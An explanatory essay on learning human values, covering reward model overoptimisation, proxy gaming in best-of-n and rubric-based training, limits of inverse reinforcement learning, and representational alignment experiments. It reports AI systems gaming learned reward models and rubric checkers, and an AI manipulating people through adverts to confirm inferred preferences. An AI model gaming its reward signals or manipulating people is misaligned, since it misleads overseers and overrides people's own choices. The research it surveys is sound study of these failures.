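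The comparison is good evidence about whether values can be learned. In 2008 Yudkowsky said the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". Nobody can write down the boundaries of "face" either, yet networks learned them well enough from examples. Values may still be harder to learn, because examples of good lives may not show what made them good. People are also much worse at judging plans than at judging faces, which they do extremely well. Anyone can see that green goo is wrong, but a network trained on people's opinions of plans may learn what looks good to them, including plans that fool them.

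### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, was unimpressed by the portraits. He wanted to see the image that a model rates as most face-like, and he didn't expect it to look human. A defender of the comparison replied that a face generator can be made to produce its most probable face. The website's generator, a network called a StyleGAN, turns a list of random numbers into a portrait. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. Given that list, a later version of StyleGAN produces a normal face.

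The two sides were talking about different operations. Engineers train this kind of generator together with a second network, the discriminator, which scores images on how much they resemble real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that score well, and it tends to return something close to the photographs whatever numbers it is given as input. Soares meant a search through all possible images for the one with the highest score. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and the discriminator has had hardly any training on most of the rest. Some of those may score very highly without resembling photographs, and a thorough search would find any that do.

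Adversarial examples demonstrate the problem. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. A common method is to calculate which change to each pixel would most increase the score of the wrong label, take a small step in that direction and repeat. A similar procedure produced Google's DeepDream pictures of 2015, which are full of misplaced eyes and dogs' heads. One person predicted equally strange results from a face discriminator but admitted not having tried it. Applying the same search to a human brain's face recognition might also produce something grotesque, or perhaps just a cartoon.

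A procedure called best-of-n covers the range between sampling and maximising. The system draws n outputs from a generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one output in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. The chance of ending up with a bad output is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n,

which is 0.01% for n = 1, about 1% for n = 100, 63% for n = 10,000 and 99.8% for n = 60,000. The scoring network is equally accurate in all four cases.

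Sampling produces typical examples, but people often want something better. Someone who needs a really good essay has little use for a typical one. The most probable essay is even worse, since under a language model it may be a single word. A generator's most probable output looks fine when it has learned faces, but this doesn't hold for everything a network can learn. Designers can combine a classifier with a generator, so that the classifier steers the output towards what they want while the generator keeps it realistic. This suits faces, because good pictures of faces are also typical ones. The best plans may be unlike anything in the data, in which case staying close to the data means giving some of them up.

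### Training a machine on smiles

An earlier dispute was about a proposed machine that would maximise a learned score. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned, as innate emotional values, into more intelligent machines whose reward would be human happiness.

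Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence that maximised smiles would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and that molecular pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with a particular algorithm. In an e-mail exchange that June, Yudkowsky argued that the problem was general to learning from labels and rewards, and that one can always claim some other implementation somehow avoids it. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not shown the problem to be general.

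The success of learning faces from photographs partly supports Hibbard, because it makes a very accurate recogniser of human expressions look feasible. But his machine would create things to raise the recogniser's output, which is how adversarial examples arise. The recogniser would have to be right about everything the machine could build, and accuracy on human faces doesn't show that it would be. Even if it were, a smile is only a sign of happiness, and a powerful machine might find ways to make unhappy people smile. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard acknowledged a mistake of his own.

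### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of language models now do something similar to what Hibbard proposed. They train a network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimise a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how optimising against a learned reward model affects true quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n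 or reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, the gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the original model's gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed

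R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors erode that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and disappear at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

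Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early. Gathering fresh comparisons during training should help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, k rounds of this add βd ln k to the gold score.

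Random error in the proxy can't alone explain the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of every gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so true quality never stops rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They consider adversarial examples closely related. They also warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their set-up leaves out any gap between what human raters choose and what people want.

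The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### When more optimisation keeps helping

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the top one does no harm. Errors matter when they raise the scores of the answers that optimisation favours relative to the rest.

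In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as optimisation increases. They compare a fall after a rise to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one that the proxy overrates.

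If the trouble comes from answers unlike the training data, avoiding them should help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested this by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from each score before choosing the best. On a set of maths problems, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. This is encouraging, but correct solutions to a maths problem probably look much alike, and the penalty could count against a very good plan that looks unlike other plans. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, for robots, choosing among more candidates increasingly favoured those with overoptimistic scores. A milder remedy, replacing the strict choice of the top score with a random choice weighted towards high scores, helped only modestly.

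Some current training also has the problem of the forgotten nostrils. For medical and scientific questions with no answer key, developers often have a language model check answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong checker. With the weak checker, the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong one it kept improving. Yet AI judges working without a rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong checker. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics did not specify important failings like these.

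In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline in a model with 8 billion parameters. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced that fall to about 16 points.

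These losses are much milder than a universe of smiley faces, roughly as Grace would predict. But the language models could only write answers, so even their worst outputs did little damage.

### How much optimisation the data can support

More data allows more optimisation, though the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed an idealised case in which a proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from the original. The largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

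√min(ln M, K).

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. The researchers then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The way the peak gold score changed with M closely matched the prediction, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. So Grace is right that more data helps, but doubling the gain requires quadrupling ln M. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

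In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and acts to get the best outcome according to a fixed proxy. They prove that for the average result to be acceptable, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. D grows as the acceptable level rises above what an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve. For example, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits if the acceptable level is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a billion. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

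The first theorem assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome doesn't help predict the worth of any other. This rules out generalisation, which is what makes learned faces impressive. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of equally good outcomes. They argue that the number of bits would still be enormous, but their calculation assumes that outcomes in the same cluster are equally attainable, so that reaching some member of a cluster is no easier than reaching a particular one. This seems doubtful for broad clusters, since a gardener may have no chance of growing one exact rose, petal for petal, and still be almost certain to grow a rose.

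If good outcomes form broad clusters that a learner can recognise, far fewer bits might be enough. But the learner would have to recognise them among outcomes that no one has seen or judged, because a powerful optimiser would choose from those. Face generators provide little evidence about this, since they produce faces much like the ones in their training photographs.

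## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

Face generators learn from photographs, and reward models learn from people's choices between answers. A machine might also learn values by watching how people live, which would give it far more data than any questionnaire. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function (a rule that scores actions or outcomes) from someone's behaviour. A machine with the right reward function could pursue the person's goals better than the person does.

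Behaviour depends on skill as well as goals. A chess player who loses may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be skilled and losing on purpose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved that neither observing more behaviour nor preferring simple explanations can settle such questions.

In their model, a policy π specifies what a person does in every situation, and a reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. The person's behaviour is then

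π = p(R).

An observer can learn at most a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in each situation. The policy depends on two unknowns, the person's reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

### Five explanations of a lost game

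Suppose a chess player keeps falling into the same opening trap. The natural explanation is that the player wants to win but has never learned the trap. The player could instead be perfectly rational and want to make exactly these moves. The reward function then gives one point for whatever move the player makes in each position and nothing for any other, and the planner picks the move with the most points. Or the player could be perfectly anti-rational, with a reward function that deducts a point for each of those moves and a planner that always picks the lowest score. Or the player could have no goals at all and a planner that produces the moves by reflex.

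Mindermann and Armstrong call these last three pairs of planner and reward function degenerate. They all predict every move the player will make, so no future game can refute them. A fifth explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function of the natural one. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In this explanation, the player wants to lose but plans for the opposite, and so makes the same moves as a weak player who wants to win.

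An AI that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both measured by the person's true reward function. If R is the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst possible results, and M is the size of that gap, then the AI's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to M whatever it does, because the best result under one is the worst under the other. So at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more. For example, in a game where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a helper who can't tell whether the player wants to win or lose is safest aiming for a draw, which leaves a regret of 1 out of a possible 2 either way.

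### Why simplicity does not settle it

A general preference for simple rules gets around the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in many ordinary problems, so it is natural to try it here. Let K(p,R) be the length of the shortest program that prints both the planner and the reward function. Take the simplest pair that fits π, whatever it is. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", extends a program for that pair into a program for π. Another short instruction turns π into a degenerate pair, for instance by awarding a point whenever an action matches π. If the two instructions together take at most c bits, then

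K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c.

The reversed pair is about as simple as the natural one, because adding two minus signs turns either into the other. Suppose the minus signs add at most 10 bits, and a learner gives each pair a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the pair's complexity in bits. The odds between the two pairs then start at no more than about 1,000 to 1 in either direction. Observing more behaviour never changes these odds, because both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. The odds may favour the right answer, since minus signs add length, but a different programming language could easily reverse a lead of a few bits.

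The theorem assumes that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and also knows how the environment responds to each action. Real observers know much less, so this assumption makes the result stronger. The theorem also requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the conversions take at most c bits, where c seems small. It fails for a language that has the natural pair built in, and a human brain may be a little like such a language if evolution equipped brains to understand other brains.

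Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. A planner that compares every possible move with π is slow because it computes π once for each move. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a faster planner that recognises this kind of reward function, computes π once and returns the answer.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the natural pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three informal arguments. First, the natural pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Second, it depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures, between individuals, and even for one person from one occasion to the next. Third, people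 have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method of separating goals from errors.

The argument about biases is weaker than it looks, because any complete description of behaviour has to include the effect of irrelevant numbers on chocolate prices, which adds length to every pair. The natural pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, with the degenerate pairs slightly longer. Similarly, someone could describe the universe as an empty initial state plus a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. That description can be only a few bits longer than the shortest one with genuine laws, yet nobody thinks physicists should stop preferring simple laws.

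Still, every description of this kind predicts the same events, and prediction is a large part of what physicists want, but someone who wants to help a person also has to know which part of the description is the goal. The shortest program for a human being may not have separate parts for goals and errors. The reversed pair remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

### What people assume about one another

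People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what they are. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which means that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they take better actions more often. Suppose each chess position offers a good move, worth 2 to someone who wants to win, and a bad one, worth 0. A player who wants to win then picks the good move with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. A player who wants to lose, for whom the values are reversed, picks it about 12% of the time. If a player finds the good move in 8 positions out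 of 10, that result is e^12, or about 160,000, times more likely if the player wants to win than if the player wants to lose. This fairly modest assumption is enough to distinguish the two explanations, which no amount of data could do without it.

But the same calculation gives odds of 160,000 to 1 that a beginner who falls for 8 traps out of 10 wants to lose. Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would see that the student underestimates how long work takes. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality might infer, especially if this keeps happening, that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing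 them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters much in practice. In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he had tried to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, but added that he had tried to lose to his young daughter at chess without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. People can tell the two cases apart because they know what a $700,000 prize means and what playing with a child means. The theorem implies that an AI doesn't automatically have this understanding of context.

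### Does the learner have to be like us?

The theorem shows that an observer who sees only behaviour needs some assumption beyond simplicity to infer what a person wants. It doesn't establish how detailed that assumption must be or where it comes from, so it doesn't show that only a learner with human biases can learn human values.

People's shared bias in interpreting behaviour probably comes partly from culture. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People may also use themselves as a model, since anyone who has fallen into a trap while trying to win can recognise when someone else has done the same. This is also a shared bias, but a learner gets it by having a similar mind and doesn't need a separate theory of human error.

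Inferring someone's goals is also different from acquiring values. A child who comes to dislike unfairness may be imitating a parent, responding to praise or acting on an innate drive, and can do any of these without separating anyone's planner from their reward function. So the theorem is not direct evidence about how hard it is for children to acquire values.

Asking people what they want doesn't by itself get around the theorem, because π covers everything a person does, including talking. On the reversed explanation, a player who says "I want to win" wants to lose and chooses words as perversely as moves. The observer can use what people say to choose between the explanations only by assuming that they usually tell the truth about their goals. This is still a normative assumption, but it is a modest one, and a learner could hold it without having a human mind. Even then, asking won't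 reveal everything people want, because they don't always know, and the order of the questions can change their answers.

Looking inside the brain could help too, since the theorem concerns only outward behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob can hold except four tens. Bob is betting confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and infer from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the four tens. These motives are opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could see Alice's algorithm could tell which motive she had, because one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and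 calls if it is low.

This works only if the observer knows that the variable called "cards" represents the cards. A brain doesn't come with labels, so the observer needs assumptions about what its parts mean. Neuroscientists can at least test these assumptions in other ways. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested also using evolution, because natural selection built the human reward system. That is useful as a rough guide, but human goals differ from what natural selection favors.

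Armstrong himself suggested that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because human writing is full of them. He gave GPT-3 two scenarios in which Kasparov made a weak queen move, one against Deep Blue for $700,000 and one against his young daughter, whom he was encouraging to play. In its answers, Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game and probably cared more about encouraging his daughter in the second. A commenter got the same results from a version trained on human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. Armstrong added that an AI may use the words "human" and "flourishing" well in text without attaching the same meaning to them as people do.

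### How many demonstrations?

A learner can sometimes avoid the problem by copying the person without deciding what the person wants. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation, such as whether a car has just hit another one and which lane it is in. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it looks for a policy that produces about as much of each feature as the expert does, on average over time. Such a policy earns about as much reward as the expert whatever the true weights are, even if the learner's estimates of them all have the wrong sign.

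One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned every style. It gave collisions a negative weight for the "nice" style and a positive weight for the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The positive weight was correct because the driver hit the cars on purpose, but the algorithm would have learned the same weight from an incompetent driver who had the same crashes by accident. A learner that copies its teacher also does about as badly as the teacher, which removes one of the main reasons for wanting a reward function.

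Abbeel and Ng proved that, for the learner's total reward to fall short of the expert's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe m independent demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. At γ = 0.99, the learner looks roughly 100 steps ahead.

The blog post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* bases an argument about human values on this formula. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn, and that human values are learnable only because evolution passed motivation through a few narrow channels. Its author spent a few hours on the numbers and is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers themselves.

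The numbers can't support the conclusion because the formula gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but not necessary. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features marking regions that might contain rewards. Even with ε as large as 10, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations for this case, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few.

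The post also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. It is a tolerance of 0.1%, because ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 1/(1−γ) = 100. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, ε is 10 and the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000 features.

The dependence on the number of features matters most for the argument, and a later proof almost removes it. Abbeel and Ng bound the combined error in all k feature averages, so each average has to be more accurate by a factor of √k, which takes k times as many demonstrations. But they also assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the reward therefore can't exceed the largest error in any single average, so keeping each average within a fixed tolerance is enough. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) used this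 to prove a bound for a new algorithm, and their bound grows only with ln k. They believe the bound also holds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Demonstrations that suffice (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
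| Syed and Schapire, ε = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Under the newer bound, a learner needs less than twice as many demonstrations for a hundred times as many features. Values with 1,000 independent components would be only slightly harder to learn than values with 10, provided the learner already has the features.

Most of the difficulty is in meeting that proviso. A collision is easy to measure in a driving simulator, but nobody has a list of 1,000 measurements that covers friendship, fairness and everything else people care about. The post cites evidence that few dimensions are enough, including a study of a language model in which four components of its internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of training on human preferences. A commenter objected that a direction for "good" inside a model works only because the model has already learned what goodness is. The model probably has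 a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. So values may take few bits to specify given what a trained model has learned, and still be highly complex in absolute terms.

The post proposes a test. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. This is worth trying, but a positive result would show only that a learner which already understands the questions needs few dimensions to predict people's answers to them.

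### Recent work still starts from assumptions

Most newer methods still rely on assumptions but choose them more carefully. One approach is to look for every reward function that fits an expert's behaviour. According to *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025), this becomes infeasible when there are many possible situations, because the data needed grows steeply with their number. As its title suggests, the paper uses prior beliefs about what the expert is trying to achieve.

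Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values. From demonstrations and comparisons, their algorithms learn what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested the algorithms on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. What each value means was especially hard to learn in the firefighter simulation, while correlations between the values made the drivers' weights harder to learn. If the fastest road is usually also the cheapest, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether time or money matters more. The study is a useful step towards values that people can inspect, but it avoids much of the problem of telling a goal from a mistake because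 it assumes that agents act mainly on their values.

Training on human comparisons needs similar assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that any method of recovering a person's reward function from such comparisons explicitly or implicitly assumes a model of how people form their preferences. If the model describes people poorly, the learned reward function may be poor too. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tested whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in ways that fit the model more closely. This could produce cleaner data, as long as it doesn't change what people want.

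An AI that learns from people may have reasons to change them. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a system that gets someone to buy a product by showing them a manipulative advert, then takes the purchase as evidence that they like the product. In their model, even a system with the right reward function can score higher by taking control of an imperfectly rational person's behaviour, if only to make that person pursue their own goals perfectly. They acknowledge that the model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would want to protect.

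## The same value judgements taught to different learners

If the difficulty of learning values depends on the learner, the same value judgements should be easy for some learners and hard for others. The most direct test is to keep the judgements fixed and change the learner. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) did this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* by changing which actions a learner treats as similar.

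They adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from a data set about justice. The actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, paying for a cup of coffee, and refusing to pay for a taxi ride to work. Two hundred people scored the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, such as how ethical or compassionate an action is, with 20 people per quality. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions are, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

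The average similarity ratings form a table with 50 rows and 50 columns, called a similarity matrix. A matrix like this serves as the learner's representation because it contains all the learner knows about the actions in advance. The researchers could give the learner the human matrix or a different one. Representational alignment is the degree to which two matrices agree. Wynn and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs have the same order of similarity in both matrices and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

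At each of 1,000 steps, the learner gets a random selection of 10 actions, picks one and receives that action's average human score, plus a little noise. A choice counts as bad if its score is below 50. In the experiments with human scores, the learner practises on 25 of the actions, then chooses among the other 25 without further feedback.

### How the wrong similarities mislead

One of the learning methods, Gaussian process regression, predicts the score of a new action from the scores of known ones and gives more weight to those that are similar. Suppose the learner knows two actions, with scores y₁ and y₂ on a scale where 0 is neutral. Their similarity to each other is c, and the new action's similarities to them are c₁ and c₂. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is

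ŷ = [c₁(y₁ − c·y₂) + c₂(y₂ − c·y₁)] / (1 − c²).

Suppose stealing the quarter scores −3, buying the coffee scores +3, and the two have nothing in common, so c = 0. The prediction for a new action is then c₁y₁ + c₂y₂. If the new action is refusing to pay the taxi driver, a person might give it a similarity of 0.6 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee, which predicts 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.5. Another learner might correctly apply the same formula to the same data but judge similarity by wording. Because the taxi and coffee descriptions both contain the word "pay", it might give 0.1 to stealing and 0.6 to buying coffee. It would then predict +1.5 and refuse to pay the driver.

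Wynn and colleagues also analysed a new action that is equally similar to both known ones. If that similarity is s and the similarity between the known actions is c, the prediction simplifies to s(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + c). With both scores at −3, s = 0.6 and c = 0.5, it is −2.4. Lowering s by 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.4, while lowering c by 0.1 changes it by about 0.17. Misjudging how similar new cases are to familiar ones therefore causes larger errors than misjudging how similar the familiar ones are to each other, and the experiments with human scores supported this.

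### What the learners did

The researchers first ran simulations in which each action had an invented moral score between −3 and 3. They computed the similarity matrix from these scores, so that actions with close scores counted as similar. Then they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recomputed the matrix, while the rewards still followed the original scores. They did this more than 2,300 times across three learning methods. The closer the corrupted matrix was to the true one, the higher the average reward (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the method) and the fewer the immoral choices (−0.70 to −0.80). Learners with more accurate matrices also needed to try fewer different actions to learn the scores. When the matrix was too far from the true one, learners using it did worse than a baseline method that learned about each action separately.

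A perfect matrix nearly reveals the answers in these simulations, because it shows which actions have similar scores. The experiments with human scores are a fairer test, since people rated how similar the actions were in general. Wynn and colleagues took similarity matrices from 20 language models. Sixteen turn a text into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists measures how different the texts are. The researchers asked the other four, all versions of GPT, to rate how related two actions were. GPT-4 came closest to the human matrix, with a correlation of 0.40, and the weakest models reached 0.06.

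For moral scores, the correlation between a model's alignment and its average reward was 0.36 on the practised actions and 0.63 on the new ones. Better-aligned models made fewer bad choices among the new actions (correlation −0.69), but slightly more among the practised ones (0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices had scores just below 50, while severely bad choices became much rarer.

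Twenty models differ in many ways besides their similarity matrices, so these correlations alone don't show what caused the improvement. But the researchers also moved each model's matrix step by step towards the human one, and this improved the results for every model. As a further control, they used a matrix based only on the number of characters in each description, and a task of learning that number. The table gives average scores out of 100 and bad or low-scoring choices per 1,000.

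| What the learner had to learn | Similarity based on | Score, practised actions | Bad choices, practised | Score, new actions | Bad choices, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Morality | Text length | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Text length | Human ratings | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The two learners in the morality rows had the same moral scores to learn from and the same number of steps. One made 38 bad choices in practice and the other 594. A learner that simply kept a separate record for each action could have found out all 25 scores in a few dozen tries, because there was so little noise. So the wrong similarities were worse than none. The human matrix lost its advantage in practice when the task was to learn text length, so it isn't just a better matrix for every purpose. (Neither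 matrix helped much with the length of new descriptions. Wynn and colleagues found that the length-based learner's result there depended heavily on which actions it had practised on.)

The ten qualities were morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, popularity, social status and difficulty. For all except difficulty, better-aligned models scored higher on new actions, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. For difficulty, the correlation was −0.24. The researchers suspect this is because how hard something is depends on who is doing it. Difficulty is hardly a value, and most of the other qualities are moral judgements, so the experiment provides little evidence about drives or considered ideals.

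These results are good evidence that the difficulty of learning values depends on the learner, as the Occam bound also implies for learners with different priors. They are weaker evidence about how a learner could acquire the right similarities. People may rate stealing a quarter and cheating a taxi driver as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the matrix of human similarity ratings already contains some of the morality that the learner is supposed to learn.

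The experiment also used only fifty actions from one area of ethics, a tiny sample of what people care about, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The learners' representations were frozen, whereas a child or a neural network can change what it treats as similar as it learns. When the researchers let nine chat models choose actions directly, with past rewards listed in the prompt, all averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run. Alignment correlated only weakly with reward in this test (0.1), probably because the models had already had so much training on human preferences that the task was too easy for them.

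### Similarity in larger models

Later work has studied models whose representations can change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They then measured how far each round of training moved the model towards or away from 66 values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted them much better (0.45). So in full-sized networks too, what a learner treats as similar helps determine how it generalises, and this may differ from what the written descriptions suggest.

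Liu and colleagues also found that the models' similarity matrices were much alike, with an average correlation of 0.84. This limits how much the difficulty depends on the learner in practice, at least among language models, which learn from broadly similar text.

Language models seem to resemble people less than they resemble one another. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models with human judgements of everyday behaviour. People regard killing as a more typical harm than slapping, for example. For each moral category, the researchers checked whether the actions people found more typical were also closer to the category's centre in the model's internal representation. The correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. In 18 of the 23 models, the representations of care and harm pointed in similar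 directions rather than opposite ones.

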